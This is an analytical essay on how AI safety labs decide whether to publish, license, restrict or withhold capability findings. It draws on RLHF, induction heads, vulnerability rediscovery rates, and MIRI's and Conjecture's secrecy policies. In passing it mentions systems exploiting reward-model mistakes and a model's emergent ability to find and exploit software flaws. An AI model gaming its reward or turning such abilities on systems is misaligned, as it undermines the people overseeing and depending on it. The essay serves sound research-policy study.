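# How safety-focused AI labs handle capability advances they did not set out to make

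## What counts as an incidental capability discovery, and what a lab can do with it

An incidental capability discovery is a finding that raises or reveals an AI system's capabilities, made during work aimed at safety. Capabilities here include anything a system can do, whether or not anyone wants it to. Researchers at safety-focused labs look for ways to keep AI systems honest, controllable and hard to misuse. In the process, they occasionally find a technique that makes systems more capable, or evidence that a system can already do something dangerous.

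Such a finding is usually dual-use, meaning that people can use it to do serious harm as well as good. It may also be an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for true information whose spread can cause harm. Cryptographers, military patent officials and virologists had to decide what to do with such findings before AI labs did, so there has been more time to see the results of their decisions.

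### Three kinds of discovery

A safety method can make models more capable as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this a capabilities externality. They describe a researcher who chooses a safety metric and works on a model until its score improves. The score can improve with or without a rise in the model's general ability. If both rise, it is hard to say whether anyone is safer, because a more intelligent model avoids more mistakes but is also more useful to someone malicious.

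Their examples are goals that sound like pure safety. Training a model on what its users prefer, most famously through human feedback, looks like a way to teach it human values, but users prefer smarter models, so the training tends to produce a smarter model. Truthfulness combines honesty, calibration (being only as confident as one's record warrants), and accuracy, which is a capability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure safety and general ability together, and to prefer methods that improve safety without changing general ability. They show this is possible for anomaly detection, the ability to notice unfamiliar inputs. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones also detect anomalies better, yet some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy. The advice is sensible, but researchers who follow it will find only the side effects they think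 to measure, and a lab still has to decide what to do with a method that also raises general ability.

An insight into how models work can raise capability with less warning. Suppose a team is tracing how a model stores facts, hoping to catch it lying, and notices that half of the model's layers contribute almost nothing. The finding helps explain the model, but anyone who reads it could also use it to train a cheaper one. The team has no safety score to compare with a capability score, only a better understanding of the model, which is useful for most things someone might want to do with it.

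Testing can also reveal a dangerous ability that a model already has. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, finds and exploits software flaws far better than its predecessors. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not train it for this, and that the ability emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. This is a borderline case of an incidental discovery, because Anthropic set out to build a more capable model but was not aiming for hacking ability. It also differs from the discovery of a new method because the model keeps the ability even if the lab says nothing about it, so the lab has to decide who can use the model as well as whom to tell about the ability.

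### Four choices and three outcomes

A lab with such a finding can publish, license, restrict or withhold it. Publishing lets anyone read and use it. Licensing lets others use it under a contract, which may require a fee or forbid certain purposes. Restricting lets only selected people use a system or read a result. Withholding means telling nobody outside the lab, except perhaps a government. The lab can brief officials whichever option it chooses, for example a month before publishing. A transfer rule is any law, contract or internal policy that settles who may learn or use the discovery, and on what terms.

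A lab rarely makes one decision about a whole finding. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the pieces that AI researchers can release separately: the basic idea, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks, and easy-to-use tools. The paper discusses GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI described the model but at first withheld the weights of its larger versions. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to run. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version the same year to argue that withholding the last piece achieves little once the others are out.

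Three outcomes matter for comparing transfer rules. The first is how widely a finding spreads, and in particular how much spillover there is, meaning use by people its finders did not intend to help. The second is what a lab and others lose when the lab keeps a finding secret. Shevlane and Dafoe name several benefits of open science that are unrelated to security, including faster research, economic growth and the chance for outsiders to see what a lab is doing and hold it to account. Secrecy reduces each of these, but the losses are hard to count because there is no record of experiments that nobody ran. The third outcome, and the slowest to appear, is mission drift, a gradual shift of an organisation's work from its stated purpose to whatever brings in income or is rewarded by its partners.

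Economists often use difference-in-differences to separate a rule's effect from everything else that happened at the time. They take the change in a group that the rule affected and subtract the change over the same period in a similar group that it did not affect. The result is the rule's effect, provided that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Mosk uses this method for Mythos, comparing large American firms that had early access with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had none, and finds that access more than doubled the number of software flaws the American firms disclosed. Such studies are most open to challenge on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed equally. Mosk acknowledges that Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, and therefore has to argue that the effect of those rules did not change in the same months.

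### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

People who favour publishing a dangerous finding often argue that defenders need it as much as attackers do. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that both sides gain and ask which gains more. Attackers gain less if they would have worked the finding out themselves or got it from each other, or if they lack the ability to use it. Publication therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the finding but not skilled enough to have made it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and it shifts with what the lab releases. An idea alone mostly helps experts who nearly had it. Code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help people who could not have paid for the training.

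Defenders might also have known already. If they did not, publication helps them to the extent that a fix exists and is easy to distribute. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. But when a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one in 2003, the only complete fix was to stop using master keys. Publication helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters.

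Shevlane and Dafoe think much of AI resembles locks more than software, because the weaknesses it exploits are often hard to patch. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no patch can fix. Software that detects fakes helps only partly, because attackers can train their systems to evade it and someone would have to monitor ordinary calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than in computer security.

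This argument rests on well-chosen examples, and Shevlane and Dafoe call their analysis preliminary. Its benchmark for an easy fix is also a little optimistic. In *SoK*, a review of AI and software flaws, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) compared programmes that report flaws to the people who maintain the code. When finders sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, the maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26% of them, compared with 58 to 94% for programmes that picked their reports carefully. So even flaws that are easy to patch may go unpatched. A model that finds flaws is a harder case, because even if every flaw it finds is patched, no patch removes the ability to find more.

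Shevlane and Dafoe dismiss a popular defence of publishing, which is that some other group will soon publish the same thing. Every group can say this, and if all of them act on it, everything gets published. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That seems right as a way to choose a norm for the field. It is less convincing for a single lab that knows a rival's paper is a month away, because withholding its own result would delay publication by one month, whatever the norm should be.

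### When the least cautious lab decides

Leaving each lab to judge for itself is risky because labs make mistakes, and only some mistakes get corrected. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) opens with a hypothetical incidental discovery. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Most think publishing would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the strain at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

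Their model is short. Let V be the true value of publishing to the common good, so that a negative V means the finding should stay secret. There are N labs. Each estimates V with a random error, independent of the others' errors, and publishes if its estimate comes out above zero. If V is negative, a lab publishes by mistake whenever its error is larger than −V. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is no larger than x. Then one lab's chance of a wrong release is p = 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one of N labs makes it is

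P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If V = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a single lab publishes wrongly about 16% of the time. With four labs, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. None of these labs is selfish or reckless, and their average estimate may be very good, but the highest estimate determines whether the result is published.

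Bostrom and colleagues suggest several solutions. The labs could pool what they know, although sharing an information hazard may itself cause the harm. They could decide by majority vote, which in effect follows the middle estimate instead of the highest. Or each lab could require a higher estimate before publishing. If the true values of such findings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, two labs should each publish only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four labs only when it exceeds 1. A lab can do this without contacting the others, but it needs a rough idea of how many there are.

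The unilateralist's curse also has a reverse form. When any one of several people can block a decision, the most pessimistic person determines the outcome, and too little gets done. A lab that requires every reviewer to approve a paper creates this bias.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the best-known objection, that people who defied their peers have often turned out to be right. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought it wrong. They reply that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable, and that past societies pushed so hard towards conformity that the curse may have been a useful counterweight. An online response, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, relies heavily on this concession. Another, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects that people wrongly treat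 the curse as a flaw in collective action as such, when agents who allow for their own fallibility suffer much less from it. That is correct, and the raised bar in the original paper is an example, though real labs may not raise theirs. For AI, the model's weakest assumption is probably that errors are independent. Labs that read the same papers and hire each other's staff will tend to be wrong together, which makes a lone rash release less likely but also makes a majority vote less of a safeguard.

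### How long a secret lasts

A lab that withholds a finding buys time, and a simple model gives an idea of how much. Let r be the rate per year at which others rediscover the finding without access to the lab's work, and l the rate at which it leaks. Suppose both rates are constant and independent of each other. Then in any short interval the chance that the secret ends is (r + l) times the length of the interval, the chance that it survives t years is e^(−(r + l)t), and the expected head start is

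1/(r + l) years.

For a hypothetical finding with r = 0.3 and l = 0.1, the expected head start is 1/0.4, or 2.5 years, though about a third of such secrets would end within the first year. If many groups are close to the finding, so that r = 2 with the same l, the expected head start is 1/2.1, or just under six months.

If the labs could stop every leak, the first would gain about ten months and the second nine days. Guards, codenames and separate networks are therefore worth paying for only when rediscovery is slow.

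A head start is also only as useful as what defenders do with it. Lbath and colleagues found that vendors in one long-running disclosure programme took a median of 96 to 119 days, depending on the year, to release a fix after a report. Six months is enough for that, with little to spare, but far too short to change how people decide whom to trust on the phone.

### How often others find the same thing

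Researchers have estimated r for software flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, uses data from 2002 to 2016 on more than 200 exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw, and the flaws behind them. All the flaws were zero-days, meaning that no public fix existed when a group of specialists found them. Outsiders found and disclosed about 0.87% of a given stockpile within 90 days, 5.7% within a year, and 40% over the full fourteen years.

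Ablon and Bogart also estimate that exploits last 6.9 years on average, but the head-start formula gives about 17 years at a constant rate of 5.7% a year. The difference may be partly because the rate was not constant. When others found a flaw, they often did so within the first year, and rediscovery was faster for flaws found after 2008.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives a higher number. The corrected version, from October 2017, reports that two or more parties independently found 12.7% of more than 2,600 flaws, ranging from 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android operating system. The first version, from July, had put the figure at 15 to 20% within a year, but it relied on the duplicate labels in Chrome's bug database, and many of those duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting twice. The corrected figure is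 a share of all the flaws in the data, so it cannot simply go into the formula as a yearly rate.

The gap between the two studies is plausible because they counted flaws from different sources. RAND's came from specialists who kept them secret, while Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had reported to the makers of popular software, where many others were looking. Ablon and Bogart themselves suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws from those who hunt in public, and use different techniques. A rediscovery rate therefore depends as much on who is searching, and how many of them there are, as on the finding itself. The rate can also jump, as when two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for three years.

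AI tools seem to be causing a jump of this kind, because they let many people search in much the same way. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, wrote on a security mailing list in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo, the period when the finder and maintainer keep a flaw secret while a fix is prepared. Bagnall (2026), writing from the Samba file-sharing project in the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs are reported more than once. Lbath and colleagues mention a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks in October, and attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended.

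These are maintainers' impressions and a single incident, and a small experiment points the other way. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three publicly available models the exact files that contained six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few to settle much, and both observations could easily be true at once, with reports of ordinary flaws now reaching several inboxes while the hardest flaws go unfound until the next model is publicly released.

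The rate could be lower or higher for AI methods than for software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a scientific discovery is normally harder to make than a flaw is to find, and that very few people outside the field could have had the original insight in a given AI paper, which suggests a low rate. But the few people capable of such insights work on the same problems from the same literature, whereas people looking for flaws are spread across millions of lines of code. Releasing a model built with a secret method could also raise the rate, because rivals then know there is something to look for.

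The closest thing to a measurement suggests a high rate. Lbath and colleagues compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained weights anyone can download, on twelve security benchmarks. The open-weight models reached the same scores about eight months later. The UK's AI Security Institute and the research organisation Epoch AI have reported gaps of four to seven months. If a lab's head start is four to eight months, r + l is between 1.5 and 3 a year, about 25 to 50 times RAND's figure for software flaws. This probably overstates the rate for a particular method, since a rival can reach the same score with a different one. But a dangerous ability is just as dangerous whichever method produces it, so a lab that finds one in its own model should plan for others to have it within months.

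## Training from human feedback: a safety method published in full

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' output. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI lab, published the modern version in 2017, partly because they worried that AI systems would pursue goals their makers did not intend. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. RLHF is probably the clearest case of a safety method that also made AI more useful and profitable. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether developing it openly did more harm than good.

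### How the training works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. Someone has to write the rule that sets the reward. In a video game, the rule can simply use the score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out that it is hard to write such a rule for scrambling an egg. A system might satisfy a simple rule without scrambling the egg properly. They link this problem to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values, and propose learning the reward from people instead.

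A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, scores the behaviour in each clip, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the person's choices. If R_A and R_B are the total scores of clips A and B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)).

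If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and a one-point lead raises it to 73%. Meanwhile, the system learns to earn high scores from the reward model through ordinary reinforcement learning. People keep judging its latest behaviour because otherwise the system can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Training this way takes little human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, a movement that would be very hard to describe in a handwritten reward rule.

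### From backflips to ChatGPT

OpenAI researchers then applied the method to language, first to continue text in a given style and then to write summaries. InstructGPT was the step that mattered commercially. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* as a project of OpenAI's alignment team. The team started with GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to do what a user asks.

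About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the language model practised on about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers, learning to maximise

r − β log(π/π₀).

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, π is the probability that the current model gives to that answer, and π₀ is the probability that the imitation-only model gives to it. The second term penalises the model for moving away from the imitation-only version, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

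In the main test, contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose data the team had not used in training. They preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

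The test measured which answers people preferred rather than how much each model knew, and the largest InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. The prompts also came from people using earlier versions of InstructGPT, though the result barely changed on prompts written for GPT-3. A bigger problem is that the judges came from the same small, mostly English-speaking group whose preferences had shaped the model. A second group of judges, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences, but the same suppliers had recruited both groups.

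InstructGPT was a partial success as a safety method. In tasks such as summarising a given text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but its output was more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for toxicity. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, and they write that the model's greatest limitation is perhaps that it follows harmful instructions.

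ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, offered this kind of training to the public in a free chat window.

### Whether the method did net harm

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, left OpenAI in 2021 and defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that researchers need to solve basic alignment problems before they can make much progress on hard ones. Several proposals for supervising AI systems that outperform people, such as having two systems debate in front of a human judge, depend on the same methods for learning from expensive human opinions. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought those methods were impractical.

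Christiano argues that human feedback added little commercial value, because imitating good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway once it mattered to them. He also argues that avoiding it would have left people underestimating AI for longer, with a more abrupt change when they noticed. He offers what he calls a wild guess that his work at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

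Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that human feedback was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that its effect was comparable to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He raised his estimate of its impact by half when analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any consumer app they could recall. Christiano thought people were mostly reacting to the convenient chat window and to progress since GPT-3 that they had not noticed.

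Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than it sounded. Christiano eventually estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought human-level AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Both figures are guesses, and neither covers Habryka's biggest worry apart from speed, that more companies would join the race and make regulation harder.

The InstructGPT results count against Christiano's claim about imitation. Contractors preferred the full model to the imitation-only version of the same size 73% of the time, which is a large gap if the full method adds little. Later comparisons are less clear. OpenAI released one version of GPT-3 that had learned by imitating highly rated answers and then another that had learned from a reward model. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them, but commenters pointed out that their underlying data may have differed too. Habryka's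 own example was Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, notorious for its hostile replies. He guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, but another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly.

### Who else was close

Christiano's better argument is that others would have developed the method anyway. The 2017 paper lists ten earlier papers, from 2011 to 2016, on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two of these, and that their main contribution was to make it work with modern neural networks on harder tasks. By 2019, other researchers were using human feedback to train systems for dialogue and translation. By 2021, rivals were also teaching models to follow instructions with a weaker method, which was to train them on large collections of public language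 tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues tried two of those collections on GPT-3, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the results nearly 80% of the time.

Habryka objected that Anthropic was the only other lab focused on capabilities that had built its own version before ChatGPT, and many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI. This overlooks DeepMind, which announced Sparrow, a chatbot also trained from human feedback, in September 2022. But DeepMind researchers had helped to write the 2017 paper, so the labs that took the method furthest before ChatGPT were mostly ones whose staff had helped to develop it.

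That suggests independent rediscovery would have been slow, as Habryka believes, and that the paper itself did not spread the method very far. The paper was public for five years, but the race began only when a product showed that the method was worth money. If OpenAI had kept the method secret and still released ChatGPT, it would have started much the same race, with rivals a little further behind. Working from the earlier papers and DeepMind's knowledge, a well-funded lab could probably have caught up within a year or two. Most of the harm critics describe came from the decision to sell the method's results, and a policy on publishing papers would not have prevented it.

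One commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it did neither good nor harm. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, which is true, but it matters for the race as well as for safety. Whether the overall effect was good depends on what safety researchers did with the extra years. Christiano concedes that he expected follow-up techniques such as debate to start working on fairly small language models, and that he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred in size. Most of them did not work well even on GPT-3, so safety researchers would have lost less than he had expected by waiting for companies to develop the basic method.

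### Induction heads and the H3 model

A second example comes from interpretability research, which studies how models work inside. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each word with the words before it. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" appears once in a text, an induction head makes "Lovelace" likely after the next "Ada". The researchers argued that induction heads account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

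Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, because doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models, which carry a running summary forward instead, need much less computation but had been worse at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the Anthropic work to find out why. They tested small models on the task that induction heads perform. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 36% and 7%. The researchers then designed a new layer, H3, to supply the missing abilities, and it also scored 100%.

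The improvement carried over to ordinary text. On perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, the better of the older state space models scored 24.0, H3 scored 21.0 and a transformer scored 20.6. When Fu and colleagues added two attention layers to H3, it scored 19.6. But an older state space model with two attention layers scored 19.8, so most of the advantage over the transformer came from combining attention with a state space model, which did not require H3.

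The forum post *Interpretability externalities case study* presents H3 as a real example of a danger that had seemed theoretical. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, replied that people had credited interpretability with capability advances before, and that as far as he knew none had improved the best models or lasted as models grew. He added that because so few advances last, each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could matter a great deal.

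### The debate about publishing interpretability

H3 also helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They find no general answer and recommend deciding case by case. Work with a high potential to raise capabilities should go first to a few trusted people, and the rest can go to everyone. There are also options between a private document and a conference paper, such as a specialist forum where most readers care about safety. They also warn against relying on a good track record, because a few findings have most of the impact. A researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about whether publishing a major one would be safe.

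Far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, and commenters drew opposite conclusions from this. Some argued for publishing because a new result adds much more to a small field than to a large one. Others argued against it because the larger field will make more use of whatever the smaller one publishes. Which side is right depends on whether capability researchers are short of ideas. If they are, another way to improve a model could help them a lot, but it would hardly help if they already have plenty.

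Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thinks the choice of project matters more than the choice to publish. He argues that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. This is good advice when results are foreseeable, but the team that described induction heads could hardly have predicted H3.

### Interpretability as a training tool

By 2026, interpretability and training were more directly connected. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in general capabilities increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Training on human feedback is one of these techniques, so a tool that improves it could now raise capabilities more than it would have in 2022.

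*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) proposes such a tool for OLMo, a family of open language models. The problem is that people's choices can reward things nobody meant to reward. Suppose raters tend to pick confident-sounding answers. The method pushes the model's internal state towards the concept of confidence and measures how much more likely a given answer becomes:

A = log π_c − log π,

where π is the answer's usual probability and π_c its probability after the push. The method then treats a multiple of A as the part of the reward that came from confidence, and removes it. A safety team could use this to make a model less flattering, and a product team could use it to get more out of the same data.

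Other results are less encouraging for both teams. *reward-lens* (2026) presents software for looking inside reward models. On two reward models in real use, a standard method for estimating which components matter failed to predict which ones affected the score. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues, more positively, that studying attention has led to many fundamental improvements in models. But it counts informal analysis and trial and error as interpretability, which makes its claim much easier to satisfy than the one Chan was denying. Interpretability is now one of the tools used in training, but there is still little sign that it has produced a large jump in capability.

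### Telling safety progress from capability progress

A lab that wants to publish only the safe part of its work has to be able to identify that part. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether the usual safety benchmarks can be used to identify it. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability into one capability score per model, using weights from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of results along which the models differ most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings, which ranges from −100% (reverse order) to 100% (same order).

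| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear (Sycophancy) | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

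Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

The high correlation for human preference fits what happened with InstructGPT, but it does not show that human feedback only raises capability. The correlations were measured across many models, most of which differ in size and data. InstructGPT and GPT-3 started from the same training, so InstructGPT's better TruthfulQA results cannot have come from a bigger model. To judge a particular method, a lab has to test the same model before and after applying it.

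Later work suggests that the individual correlations are less reliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) reran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model has to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test, but the share of safe records correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 when they had tested just nine models. Ren and colleagues used more than nine models, but their results could depend just as much on the choice of metric. They found this themselves for calibration, where one common measure tracked accuracy almost perfectly and another barely did.

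*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes that capability and safety improvements are only partly correlated. Training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by more than general progress would predict. Some safety work therefore seems separable from capability work, though a lab cannot tell which safety work this is from a benchmark's name.

### Secrecy and the supply of safety methods

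The case against publishing starts from the idea that understanding a model helps people improve it. In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post, James Payor argued that each gain in understanding gives researchers some slack, which capability researchers use up by building larger, more complicated networks. Payor would share most interpretability work only with a small group. Another commenter doubted that anyone could learn enough to align a powerful system without also learning most of how to build one.

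The case for publishing is partly economic. A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to keep from those who have not paid. Companies tend to produce too little of it because they bear the whole cost and receive only part of the benefit. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that safety research at leading AI companies has this problem, since its upfront costs are high and much of the benefit goes to others. If labs keep their methods secret, each one has to pay to rediscover them, and labs that cannot afford to will not have them.

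Secrecy also slows improvement. The commenter 1a3orn compared interpretability tools to the open-source software that AI researchers use every day, which became good because thousands of people used it, complained about it and fixed it. 1a3orn would accept AI capabilities arriving six months earlier in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models. That trade is reasonable if the tools work, but bad if they turn out to be useful mainly for making models stronger.

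The public-good argument is strongest for methods that customers would not pay for, such as a better test for deception. No company has much reason to develop these for its rivals, and publishing them does little to speed up the race. Human feedback was different because it made models more attractive to customers, which spread the safety benefits but also brought in the investment. Ouyang and colleagues saw this appeal as an advantage, because labs may not adopt a safety method that makes their models worse.

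It also limits what secrecy could have achieved, because rivals will look for any obviously profitable method, and by the end of 2022 human feedback was one. A deep insight into how models work could still be worth withholding if few others were close to it.

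## MIRI, Conjecture and Anthropic: keeping research results private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, decided in 2018 to keep most of its research private. It was looking for deep insights into how intelligent systems could work, and few other groups were looking for the same ones. Conjecture, a London start-up, adopted a more detailed secrecy policy in 2022. Anthropic, which is much larger and sells its models, decides case by case what to publish. All three feared that their safety research would help others build more powerful AI.

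### MIRI's default

In November 2018, MIRI adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", reversing the usual research practice of publishing results unless there is a reason not to. Most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the policy and the research it would cover. MIRI worked on what he called deconfusion, or finding concepts clear enough that people can think about a subject without talking nonsense. One result was logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. Machine learning researchers had no practical use for it, but MIRI still tried to make sure it was not dangerous before releasing it. In 2017 MIRI began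 a programme to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections by which neural networks learn. Soares wanted a method that would be transparent and easier to align from the start.

His main worry was that nobody could predict where such an insight would lead. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so the user knows how large the rounding error can be. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster, and if MIRI's discoveries were like that, MIRI should share them as widely as possible. Nobody can pick out the cats in a set of photographs with probability theory alone, but it was central to developing programs that can. An insight of that kind might start new lines of capability research five or ten years later, and MIRI could not tell in advance which kind it had.

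Soares also argued that secrecy would help researchers think. Those who expected to publish were avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they usually had not yet put in the effort to check whether an idea was. At closed retreats MIRI had tried, where everyone agreed to share nothing outside, participants reported thinking more freely. Under the new policy, researchers could discuss an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before making it public.

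Finally, MIRI could not withdraw a result once it was published. By waiting, it could learn more about what the result led to, then choose whether to tell everyone or only another closed research group. Soares acknowledged that waiting also gives others less time to build on a result and makes them more likely to waste effort finding it themselves.

He listed five costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and judge how good they were.
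- It would do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere.
- It would get less feedback from visitors and other scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would take time and strain relationships.

Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial. He hoped to partly offset the first and was not very worried about the second, because he thought outsiders got little from half-finished ideas. He expected MIRI to bear the others in full, but still thought the policy would speed up its research considerably overall.

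The point about unpredictability is a good one for basic research. By the head-start formula, MIRI could also expect its secrets to last, since almost nobody else was working in the same way. For the same reason, though, almost nobody was ready to exploit a published result, and Soares himself guessed that most outsiders would find the work of no practical interest. The claim about freer thinking has less support because it rests on what participants said about their own thinking, and people who feel freer may just have more bad ideas. Outside criticism is one way to identify bad ideas, and the policy reduced it.

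### What happened to MIRI's programme

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the programme had largely failed. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it the organisation's main work. MIRI changed direction in 2023, and in January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said policy and communications would probably take priority over research. By then MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and public discussion after ChatGPT's release gave it some hope that they might.

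Secrecy could have contributed to the failure. An outside critic might have spotted a dead end in 2018 instead of 2020, or a reader might have joined and solved the problem. But the failure is as easy to explain without secrecy as with it. A small organisation was trying to replace the method on which almost all modern AI depends, and Soares had described the work from the start as "blue sky" research. MIRI's earlier agenda, which it had published in 2014, had not solved alignment either.

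It is impossible to settle this from the record, because nobody ran the same programme in the open and MIRI did not release the technical details that would let others judge where it went wrong. Withholding those details has a drawback that Soares did not list. Other researchers cannot learn from the failure, so someone who has the same idea as MIRI in 2030 may spend three years finding out that it does not work. It is equally hard to credit the policy with preventing harm, because research that failed probably contained little for anyone to misuse.

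MIRI turned to policy because it had lost faith in its method. Its stated aim was still to prevent a catastrophe from AI, and it announced the change openly. There is no sign that income or partners drove the change, so it was not really mission drift.

### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture assumed that its safety research would produce some findings that could hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. It published its internal policy on such findings partly so that others could hold the company to it.

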